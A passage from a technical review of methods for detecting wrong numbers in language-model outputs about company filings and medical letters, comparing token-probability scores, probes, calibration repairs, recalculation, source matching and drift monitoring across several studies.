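Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but did not record token probabilities. Recording them from an open-weight model would fill this gap, as with the medical calculations, and would give an AUROC for real annual reports. A company could do the same with its unpublished reports, which would also avoid the risk that the model saw the answers in training. The marking rule would first need to be stricter, because it rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one. It rightly accepts $1.2 billion for $1.23 billion, but it would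 also accept $1 billion.

### Token probabilities on questions about filings

The most direct evidence comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tested three open-weight models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions from two public benchmarks. The study used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about filings by large US companies, and 1,138 from TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. The models had to find the relevant values in an excerpt, calculate a change, ratio or share, and write out their working before the answer.

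Wang tested three scores from token probabilities: the mean log-probability of the whole response, the mean for the final answer, and the minimum for the final answer. The study also tested P(True), agreement among repeated answers, and a probe, which is a classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal values. Because the probe needs those values, it works only with models that users run themselves.

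Wang asked each question eight more times to find confident errors, and called an answer unanimous if all eight repeats agreed with it. The table gives AUROCs. The "best output score" is the best of the three token-probability scores and P(True).

| Model and test set | Best token-probability score, all answers | P(True), all answers | Best output score, unanimous answers | Probe, unanimous answers |
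|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FinQA | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.550 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FinQA | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.624 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-8B, TAT-QA | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.629 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAT-QA | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TAT-QA | 0.588 | 0.696 | 0.593 | 0.684 |

The best token-probability score had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.71. For comparison, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or accounting. The probe still reached 0.625 on a sample of FinQA questions by picking up superficial features of the text. Qwen3-8B's token probabilities scored slightly lower on FinQA.

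On FinQA, 15% to 23% of unanimous answers were wrong, although users would be most inclined to trust these answers. These wrong answers made up nearly two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's errors. Counting agreement among repeated answers therefore can't replace token probabilities for every model. On FinQA, it ranked Llama-3.1-8B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.820, but reached only 0.651 for Qwen3-8B.

Wang also sorted the unanimous wrong answers on FinQA by type. Between 38% and 53% were computation errors, in which the working contained all the right inputs but the result was wrong. For these, a classifier that combined the four output scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. It did little better on wrong signs (0.47 to 0.61), such as a loss reported as a gain. Wrong inputs, such as another year's revenue, were somewhat easier to detect (0.57 to 0.69).

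Scale errors were rare in these results partly because the program Wang used to mark the answers accepted those that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000. It did so because filings mix percentages with decimals and thousands with millions. It also allowed a 2% difference. Marking the doubtful cases as errors did not change the main findings, but an error by a factor of 100 or 1,000 would be serious in published accounts.

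A finance team with limited staff might review only the 20% of answers that look most suspicious. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, ranking the answers by P(True) would catch 37% of all errors and ranking them by the probe would catch 45%, compared with 20% for a random selection. Even the probe would miss more than half of the errors.

When the probe was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output scores. Both benchmarks contain questions about company reports, so training on data from the same industry does not guarantee that a detector will transfer. Wang did not test whether a threshold on token probabilities would transfer.

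### ECLIPSE and its constructed errors

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, reports a much higher AUROC for a method called ECLIPSE. Its central idea is that a model's uncertainty should fit the evidence supplied. If a filing states the revenue clearly, the model should give the same answer each time, but if the filing says nothing about revenue, consistent answers are suspicious. Singha expresses the chance of an error as

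P(error) = σ(a × (H − H*) − b × C + c)

Here H is the entropy of the model's answers, H* is the entropy that would suit the evidence, and C measures how strongly the evidence supports the answer. The constants a and b are positive, so the chance of an error rises with excess uncertainty and falls with support from the evidence.

This formula guided the choice of measurements, but the detector itself is a logistic regression, fitted to labelled examples. It works as follows.

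1. The model answers the question ten times with the evidence. Software groups answers that state the same facts, treating numbers within 1% as equal, and computes H from the shares of answers in the groups.
2. The software records the log-probability of the answer with the evidence, L₁, and without it, L₀. The difference L₁ − L₀ shows how much more likely the evidence makes the answer, as in Xiao and colleagues' comparison for discharge summaries.
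3. It multiplies this difference by 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the evidence, by 0.5 if some facts do, and by 0 if all of them do. The result is C.
4. The regression combines H, C, L₁, L₀, L₁ − L₀, L₁ / L₀ and the highest token probability in the answer.

Singha tested ECLIPSE on 100 questions about filings and earnings calls, using GPT-3.5-turbo. Each question had a correct answer and a deliberately altered one, giving 200 examples. About 35% of the altered answers had a number changed by 10% to 50%. The others named the wrong company or person (25%), reversed a direction such as "increased" (25%) or added an invented fact (15%). ECLIPSE had an AUROC of 0.89 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.93), compared with 0.50 for entropy alone.

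The paper's title claims a 92% cut in hallucinations. That figure comes from accepting only the 30% of answers that look safest. Of these, 3.3% were wrong with ECLIPSE and 43.3% with entropy alone, or about 2 and 26 errors among 60 accepted answers in a set of 200. When 90% of answers were accepted, 44.4% of those accepted were wrong, which is the lowest error rate any detector could achieve when half of all answers are wrong.

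Entropy alone probably could not have separated the correct answers from the altered ones in this test. Both answers in a pair share the same question and evidence, and H depends only on those, so it should be the same for both apart from random variation. The 92% cut is therefore an improvement over a baseline that was close to random choice. At the threshold Singha used, ECLIPSE caught 93% of the altered answers but also flagged about 22% of the correct ones. If 1% of answers were wrong, only about one in 24 flagged answers would actually be wrong.

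The altered answers are also probably easier to detect than natural errors. Someone changed them after the fact, so the model may give these errors lower probabilities than its own, as with the responses by other models that HALT scored. In Wang's study, the natural errors came mostly from wrong calculations and wrong inputs, and few of those would look like a correct figure with 15% added. If a model copies last year's revenue, for example, the filing makes that figure much more likely, and ECLIPSE would count this as support. The multiplier in step 3 also favors detection of the altered answers, because it is based on contradictions with the evidence and most of these answers were made by contradicting it. Singha acknowledges that this may inflate the result and describes the work as a controlled study of the mechanism.

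Singha repeated the test with Claude-3-Haiku, which returned no log-probabilities, and replaced them with rough estimates based on features of the answers. The AUROC fell to 0.59. This suggests that real log-probabilities matter, but the test also used a different model and 800 examples instead of 200, so the missing values may not explain the whole fall.

In the fitted weights, a higher maximum token probability went with a higher chance of error, the opposite of what Singha expected. This weight is hard to interpret by itself because several of the measurements overlap, but it gives no support to a simple threshold that accepts an answer because one token was very probable.

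### Invented amounts after financial fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune language models, training them further on examples from their own field. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether this makes summaries of financial text more reliable. They fine-tuned one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations. Each version summarised 240 passages, 80 of them from real annual reports.

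A program searched the summaries for currency amounts that were not in the passage and found them in 5.4% of the base model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the version trained on financial writing, and 90.8% of those from the version with the additional training. The last figure comes from the paper's tables, but its abstract gives 98%.

Most of the base model's 5.4% were false alarms, in which the program flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly. The 120 passages without amounts give a cleaner comparison, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. On these passages, the rate was 0.8% for the base model, 90.0% for the version trained on calculations and 96.7% for the other fine-tuned version. Li and Liu's conclusion that training on calculations makes invention worse therefore does not hold for every kind of input.

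The fine-tuned models repeated the same phrases and amounts in summaries of unrelated passages. The table shows the share of each version's summaries that contained them. None of them appeared in the base model's summaries.

| Phrase | Trained on financial writing | With questions and calculations added |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
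| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |

One passage said that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing invented revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

Li and Liu suggest flagging numbers whose tokens have a confidence below 0.8, but they did not test this or measure token probabilities. Memorised figures would probably score well above that threshold, because training has made them likely in a financial summary, whatever the passage contains. This inference may not hold for every digit. The version trained on financial writing sometimes wrote 1033 and sometimes 1038, so the last digit may have had a lower probability than the others.

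Comparing a figure's probability with and without the source passage, much as ECLIPSE does, might work better here. If USD 1011 million is about as likely without the passage as with it, the passage probably isn't its source. Nobody seems to have tried this on fine-tuned models. It is also unclear how common the problem is, since Li and Liu tested one small model and note that other training data would produce other stock figures.

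### Asking a model to check the accounts

A company might ask a language model whether a set of accounts is consistent, which doesn't require token probabilities. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested this with the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies. Panda changed one figure at a time, usually by 0.5% to 20%, so that the statements no longer agreed. In each of 14 runs, a model judged the same 43 unaltered sets and 62 altered ones. The prompt listed relationships to check, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

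| Run | Altered sets flagged | Unaltered sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed checks | 51.6% | 0% |

Seven of the runs flagged every set, so their answers did not show which accounts were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised one for every unaltered set. A company that upgraded its model could therefore make a useful check useless, even if it kept the same prompt.

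Bad arithmetic rarely caused the false alarms. Panda examined the 41 from GPT-4.1 and found that 39 pointed to real differences with harmless explanations. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the reported total current assets of $35.0 billion as wrong. The statements in the test left out smaller items that made up the difference. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by listing simplified sums that hold only if every item is shown. All fourteen runs used essentially the same prompt, so the results do not show how the models would do with a better one.

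Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result was also partly due to how Panda altered the figures. A change of 0.5% turned $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited the unusual decimals as its reason for flagging a figure. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, the model caught 79% of the errors instead of 100%, still with no false alarms. However, the test included only 43 unaltered sets, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%.

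The program with fixed checks raised no false alarms because it tested only relationships that hold exactly in these statements, but it missed nearly half of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set, because it could not account for the missing items.

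## How can a detector be repaired for a new domain, and which errors need another check?

If a detector's scores still rank right numbers above wrong ones in a new domain, new labels from that domain can be used to correct its calibration map and threshold. No map can separate confident errors from correct numbers with the same score, so finding those errors requires information that the score does not contain.

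### Labels from the new domain

The most direct repair is to check some outputs from the target domain by hand and fit the map to them. The table compares this with other repairs from Afrin and Shihab's audit of language-model judges, which used stated confidence rather than token probabilities. The last two columns show how often the map gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidences.

| Map | Labels | Average change in Brier score | Made worse | Made worse, second set of answers |
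|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, one source domain | 24 source | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature, seven pooled source domains | 168 source | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt, reweighted source domain | 24 source | −0.052 | 34% | 23% |
| Platt, target domain | 16 target | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature, target domain | 16 target | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |

Sixteen labels from the target domain did slightly better than 168 from seven other domains, but these percentages come from few cases. The pooled map and the target map do not change with the source domain, so the 448 primary transfers contain only 64 different results for each map, one per judge and target domain. The 17% is 11 of these 64 results, and the 9% is 6.

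Even the best repair left the confidences poor. It lowered the average Brier score only to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, and left the AUROC at 0.611. The results were better for the strongest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Brier score fell from 0.232 to 0.180 with a Platt map fitted on 16 target labels. This map made no transfer worse, although maps from other domains had raised the score.

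Sixteen labels would be too few for a system that is rarely wrong. If 1% of the numbers in a hospital's letters are wrong, a random sample of 16 will probably contain no errors, and finding ten errors would take about 1,000 labels. Reviewers can find errors faster by checking more of the low-scoring numbers, but they must then weight each labelled number by the inverse of its chance of being selected.

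When a team has few labels, using them to refit the map is better than using them to test whether the old map still works. Afrin and Shihab built a test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed a set limit. With 16 labels, the test rejected nothing. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, it detected only 13% of the maps that were off by more than 0.10.

### Reweighting the source data

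Source labels can sometimes replace target labels if the source examples that resemble the target count for more. Each source example x gets the weight

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

In the earlier example of copied and calculated numbers, with error rates of 1% and 21%, the calculated share rises from 20% in the source domain to 50% in the target. Copied numbers therefore get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and calculated ones 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is

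0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 21% = 11%

This is the true rate in the target domain, and finding it took no target labels.

Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weights make the average loss on the source data equal to the average loss in the target domain, so the same map is best for both. The proof relies on the assumptions described earlier, that any given input has the same chance of error in both domains and that the source data cover the target.

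In practice, the weights are unknown, and the usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If the classifier gives a text a probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c / (1 − c), multiplied by the ratio of source to target texts in the classifier's training data.

Reweighting did not change the average Brier score in the audit, which was 0.362 with or without it. The classifier used the words and word pairs in each question, and it usually separated the two domains perfectly. All the source texts therefore looked about equally unlike the target, and their weights were almost equal. The software itself worked in a simulation with overlapping domains, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as with the true weights.

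Word problems and discharge letters would probably overlap just as little. Sorting numbers more coarsely, such as into copied and calculated ones, creates more overlap, but the chance of error for numbers of the same kind may then differ between the domains. Copying a dose from a crowded medication chart may be harder than copying a number from a word problem. Reweighting seems more promising between two hospitals, or between last year's company reports and this year's.

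### Conformal prediction with weights

Similar weights can adapt conformal prediction, whose usual guarantee fails when the domain changes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using unlabelled prompts from the target domain.

1. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
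2. A classifier learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings, and its output gives a weight wᵢ to each labelled source example.
3. Each source example has a value, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The example receives the share wᵢ / (Σw + λ) of the total weight. The rest, λ / (Σw + λ), goes to an imaginary example with an infinite value. By default, λ is the largest of the weights.
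4. The cutoff is the lowest value at which the shares of all examples at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The method then uses this cutoff as ordinary conformal prediction does.

Suppose 9 of 99 source examples resemble the target and have a weight of 5, while the others have a weight of 0.5. Those nine then make up 47% of the total weight instead of 9%. If the model does badly on them, the cutoff rises and the answer sets get larger. If one source example had nearly all the weight among the 99, the imaginary example would have almost half of the total, and each set would include every possible answer.

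Lin and colleagues prove that a set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least

1 − α − Σ E[πᵢ × TVᵢ]

Here πᵢ is the share of source example i, and TVᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the values would change if example i and the new question swapped places. TVᵢ can't be computed without target labels, so the formula shows when the method should work but doesn't give a hospital a coverage figure to rely on.

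With the default λ, the method does not become more cautious when all the source weights are low, contrary to what the paper states. Halving every weight also halves λ, so the shares stay the same. Equal weights give the ordinary conformal cutoff however low they are. The method might therefore give no warning if no source example resembled the target, as in the audit.

Lin and colleagues calibrated on one of 17 subjects from the MMLU exam questions and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open-weight models. The target coverage was 90%, but with every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below that for some pairs, and with several models it fell short for more than half of them. The weighted method raised the median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where the shortfall was largest, though it also made the sets modestly larger. However, all the questions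 had six lettered options, so this shift is much smaller than one from exams to patient letters. A dose in free text has no such list, so the method would need a different score.

### Comparing a number with its neighbours

A score can also fail across domains because its typical level differs between them. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three measures based on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which is how widely the tokens' internal representations are spread. The questions asked for a product of two numbers, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appears in a list. A program wrote right and wrong answers from a template, and the model only read them.

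For the smallest errors, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.58 on counting. When the three domains were pooled, no measure exceeded 0.56, because the measures' typical values varied more between domains than between right and wrong answers.

Perturbation normalisation compares each answer with its neighbours. The software replaces the answer with the same number plus or minus 1, 2 and 5, computes the measure f for these six versions, and calculates

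normalised score = (f(answer) − mean of f(neighbours)) / standard deviation of f(neighbours)

Suppose a correct product has f = 10.0, and its neighbours average 10.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct year has f = 14.1, and its neighbours average 14.7 with the same standard deviation. Both get a normalised score of −3, so one threshold can work for both domains.

Normalisation raised the AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.96 for two measures and 0.89 for the third. These scores are higher than any of the measures reached on a single domain without normalisation, so the neighbours must do more than remove differences between domains. One reason may be that the neighbours of a slightly wrong answer can include the correct one.

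Token probabilities could replace the internal measures, with f as the log-probability of each version of the number, though Yeats and colleagues did not test this. Comparing the versions would cancel out a general drop in probabilities, such as one caused by unfamiliar vocabulary. But a model usually writes the most probable number, so its own answers would nearly always score above their neighbours, whether right or wrong. In the earlier multiplication example, the repeated 190 would score far above 189 and 191. The templated answers in the test avoided this problem because the model had not chosen them.

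The neighbours also have to suit the domain. For a dose of 12.5 mg, useful neighbours are 1.25 mg, 125 mg and 12.5 µg. For a company's revenue, they include last year's figure and the same digits in thousands instead of millions. Scoring them requires log-probabilities for text the model did not write, which are easiest to get from an open-weight model.

### Asking the model again

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that the probabilities of a number's tokens don't show. If a model uses one formula in some answers and a different one in others, the digits of each result may have probabilities near 1, but the results will differ between answers. This check doesn't require log-probabilities, but generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one.

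The method misses errors that a model makes every time. A model that has learned the Cockcroft–Gault equation without the factor for women will probably leave that factor out of every answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish between errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the prompt and unstable inference. They argue that uncertainty scores are best suited to detecting errors caused by unstable inference.

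One check for distraction is to remove the most influential keyword from the question and ask again. The model often switches to the correct answer if its first one was wrong, but more often becomes undecided if its first one was correct. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts. Each question offered two candidate answers, so this test was very different from finding a wrong figure in a report.

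Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how consistent errors affect a system that withholds doubtful answers. They grouped ten sampled answers by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, many answers, some right and some wrong, had zero entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, a system using entropy-based scores had to withhold nearly every answer to bring the error rate among accepted answers below 15%.

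### Reading the model's internal states

A probe can use information that does not show in the output. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. For each token, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of internal values at that token, and training sets w and b. The highest p within a name or date is its score. A stronger version also trains small additions to the network's weights. For the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and marked unsupported details in about 25,000 responses. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included LongFact (long factual answers) but not HealthBench (medical conversations) or MATH (competition problems).

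| Score | LongFact | HealthBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.780 |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Probe with network additions | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.875 |

These probes transferred much better than the neuron-based classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested, perhaps because the probes were trained on a larger and more varied dataset. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers lost about 0.10 in AUROC on long text. On MATH, each score covers a whole solution, so the result does not show that a probe can find the wrong number within a solution.

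On HealthBench, the stronger probe caught 71% of the unsupported details and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 numbers were wrong, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag 99 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. Their probes also target statements that conflict with general knowledge rather than with a supplied document, so they may miss a plausible dose that differs from the patient's record.

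A detector can use internal values from a different model than the one that wrote the text. When a probe on one model scored another model's responses, its AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Users of a closed model could therefore check its output by running it through an open-weight model with a probe.

A small change of format can still make a probe much less reliable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B whether the price of an item was between two limits. They fitted detectors on prices in dollars, then changed the currency format. The model's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%, but the AUROCs of most detectors fell much further.

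| Score | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on values the model uses for the task | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Counterfactual simulation takes the internal values that represent an intermediate result, inserts them into other questions, and checks whether the answers change as they should. It was the most robust method here, but it requires knowing how the network solves the task. Researchers know this for simple price comparisons but not for writing discharge letters.

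Internal values may be especially useful for detecting errors of scale. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, but a linear classifier on their internal values was right more than 90% of the time. Another probe estimated the size of numbers in scientific papers with a relative error of about 19%, which would be precise enough to notice a tenfold error but not a 5% one. Yuchi and colleagues did not test whether such a probe can detect wrong numbers in a model's own output.

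### Recalculating the result

Many calculation errors that a model makes with high confidence are easy to find by redoing the calculation in code. Output scores barely detected the computation errors in Wang's study of company filings, but a program that recalculated results from the stated inputs should catch nearly all of them.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses code for the calculation. The system looks up the rules of a medical calculator, and GPT-5.5 turns them into a Python function. The system tests the function on eight solved examples and allows up to four rounds of repair. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then extracts the inputs from the patient's notes, and the function calculates the result. On 1,100 cases from a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, the system got 86.7%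 right, compared with 62.7% for the best prompt that gave the model one worked example.

Most of the remaining errors came from misread inputs and from answers in the wrong format. The small model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but the calculators have six inputs on average, and if errors were independent, all six would be right only 86% of the time.

A hospital could use such a system as a detector by comparing its result with the number in the letter. For the woman whose kidney function the model gave as 53 mL/min, a correctly written function would return 45 and reveal the missing factor. The check needs the inputs and the right formula but no token probabilities. It fails if both systems misread the same input or use the wrong formula, and the function may contain a bug that eight examples do not reveal. Recalculation also can't check a number the model only copied.

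### Matching each figure to its source

Copied numbers should be checked against their source. In Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, a database supplies each value with an identifier, a unit, a date and the name of what it measures. The model must enclose every number it takes from the database in a tag that contains the identifier. The software that displays the text then looks up the value and compares it with the number. It marks a match as verified and a mismatch with a warning, and leaves untagged numbers unmarked. Because the software controls these marks, the model cannot make a number look verified by writing a tick next to it.

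Solatorio proves that every verified number matches a database value under the chosen rule, and that a stricter rule never verifies additional numbers. But a poorly chosen rule can still reject correctly rounded numbers or accept wrong ones. In one demonstration, the database gave Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. The software displayed a warning because it required exact equality. The rule for abbreviations such as "K" for thousand, as written, accepts a number if multiplying it by any permitted factor gives the database value. If a million were a permitted factor, $150 would be accepted when the database value is $150 million. Llama-3.3-70B often made this kind of scale error on annual reports.

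This check catches invented and miscopied figures however high their token probabilities are, and it works with any model. It requires structured data, so someone must first convert the patient record or the accounts into database entries. A figure that matches a wrong database entry would still pass, as would a correct figure in a sentence about the wrong year, because the software compares only values. The protocol does not yet cover calculated figures such as ratios. Solatorio reports no accuracy figures, and how many numbers the software can check depends on how reliably the model adds the tags.

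### Combining the checks

The table lists some typical errors and shows which of the three output checks should catch them. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, not test results. A probe might respond to any of these errors except the last, but none of the evidence shows that it would do so reliably.

| Error | Repeated sampling | Recalculation | Matching to source |
|---|---|---|---|
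| Invented amount | if the amount varies | no | yes |
| Decimal point lost in copying | if the model wavers | no | yes |
| Right inputs, wrong arithmetic | if the result varies | yes | no |
| Wrong formula | if the model wavers | yes, with the right formula | no |
| Correct figure, wrong year | if the model wavers | no | only if the check includes the year |
| Error in the source itself | no | no | no |

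Phillips and colleagues tested whether statistical signals also work better together. They trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether the answer would be right, then combined its score with others using logistic regression. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and MedicalQA contains medical questions.

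| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Log-probability and probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Repeated sampling and probe | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Combining the probe with log-probabilities worked clearly better than log-probabilities alone, but hardly better than the probe alone. Adding the probe to repeated sampling helped on trivia but slightly lowered the average AUROC on both medical sets, although Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The benefit also depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B on trivia, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.844 for sampling and 0.888 for the probe. For Ministral-8B on MedicalQA, the combination reached only 0.628, compared with 0.772 for sampling. Each test set had only about 150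 questions, so small differences mean little.

A learned combination of checks also needs labels, and its weights may not suit another domain. Flagging every number that fails any check requires no weights, but it produces more false alarms than a single check. Three independent checks that each flag 5% of correct numbers would together flag about 14%.

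## How can drift be noticed while the detector is in use?

A detector that works well when a hospital or finance team installs it can get worse later, because the documents, the language model or the way people use the system may change. Engineers call this drift. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. Operators can detect a change in the data without knowing which outputs were wrong, but they need that information to measure performance.

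No published report appears to describe drift monitoring for a token-probability detector in live use. The evidence comes from simulations and other deployed systems.

### Comparing scores without labels

For every output, software can record the score, whether the detector flagged it, the kind of document, and the number with its unit. This takes almost no extra computation or storage. A jump in the share of flagged numbers, an unfamiliar letter template, or a dose ten times larger than any in the previous month would each be a reason to investigate.

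Three common statistics compare current scores with those from a baseline period. In the first formula, pᵢ is the baseline share of outputs in score group i, and qᵢ is the current share.

- population stability index (PSI): Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)
- Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic: the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of outputs at or below that score
- Wasserstein distance: the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other

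In this invented example, a detector flags scores below 0.85, and each period contains 1,000 doses from discharge letters.

| Score | Baseline: doses | Baseline: wrong | New ward: doses | New ward: wrong | Outdated records: doses | Outdated records: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 300 | 6 | 300 | 6 |
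| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 300 | 4 | 400 | 44 |

When the hospital opens a new ward, its drugs have names that are rare in the model's training text. The model copies their doses correctly but gives them lower probabilities, so 100 scores fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Only two groups change, and the PSI is

(0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.4) × ln(0.3 / 0.4) = 0.069 + 0.029 = 0.098

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.10, because 20% of the scores are now at or below 0.80, up from 10%. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. All three measures have changed and the detector flags twice as many doses, but the model makes no more errors than before. The change adds review time without harming patients.

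In the other case, a fault delays updates to the medication records, and some letters contain doses that a doctor has since changed. The model copies the outdated doses with its usual high probabilities. The scores, the share flagged, the kinds of letter and the range of doses all stay the same, so all three statistics are zero, but the number of wrong doses that the detector accepts rises from 20 to 60. Afrin and Shihab's proof means that no statistic computed from unlabelled data can detect such changes in general.

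A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. By that rule, the new ward would just pass as stable, even though it doubles the reviewers' work. The rule also doesn't account for sample size. With ten score groups and only 100 numbers in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free monitors on language models that choose from a list of options. Each simulated stream had 200 familiar items followed by 200 that came partly or wholly from a changed source. When all the later items came from a new subject, or many of them fitted none of the listed options, a running total of the model's estimated risk raised an alarm in at least 97% of streams, usually within 13 items. But when only the frequencies of the correct options changed, monitors based on confidence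 or on the input text detected at most 1% of the changes. A test that compared the model's chosen options with their usual frequencies detected 95% of them for one model and 99% for another, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

For numbers, the equivalent would be to track the model's scores along with features of what it writes, such as the share of doses in micrograms or the usual dose of each drug. This would not have revealed the outdated records, because the old doses were ordinary.

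A team could also treat the share of flagged numbers as an estimate of the error rate. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, and raise an alarm when the share of outputs with high predicted error clearly exceeds the share with high real error in labelled source data. The method worked well in tests on tasks such as predicting house prices, even when the error predictions were fairly inaccurate.

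The method's limit on false alarms assumes that good outputs with a high predicted error do not become more common. This assumption fails in the new ward, where the number of correct doses that the detector flags rises from 80 to 180. With the outdated records, the assumption holds, but the method raises no alarm because the share of flagged doses stays at 10%.

### Sampling the numbers that nobody checks

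Reviewers check the flagged numbers anyway, so their results show how many flags are false alarms. To estimate misses, someone must also check a random sample of unflagged numbers against a reliable source.

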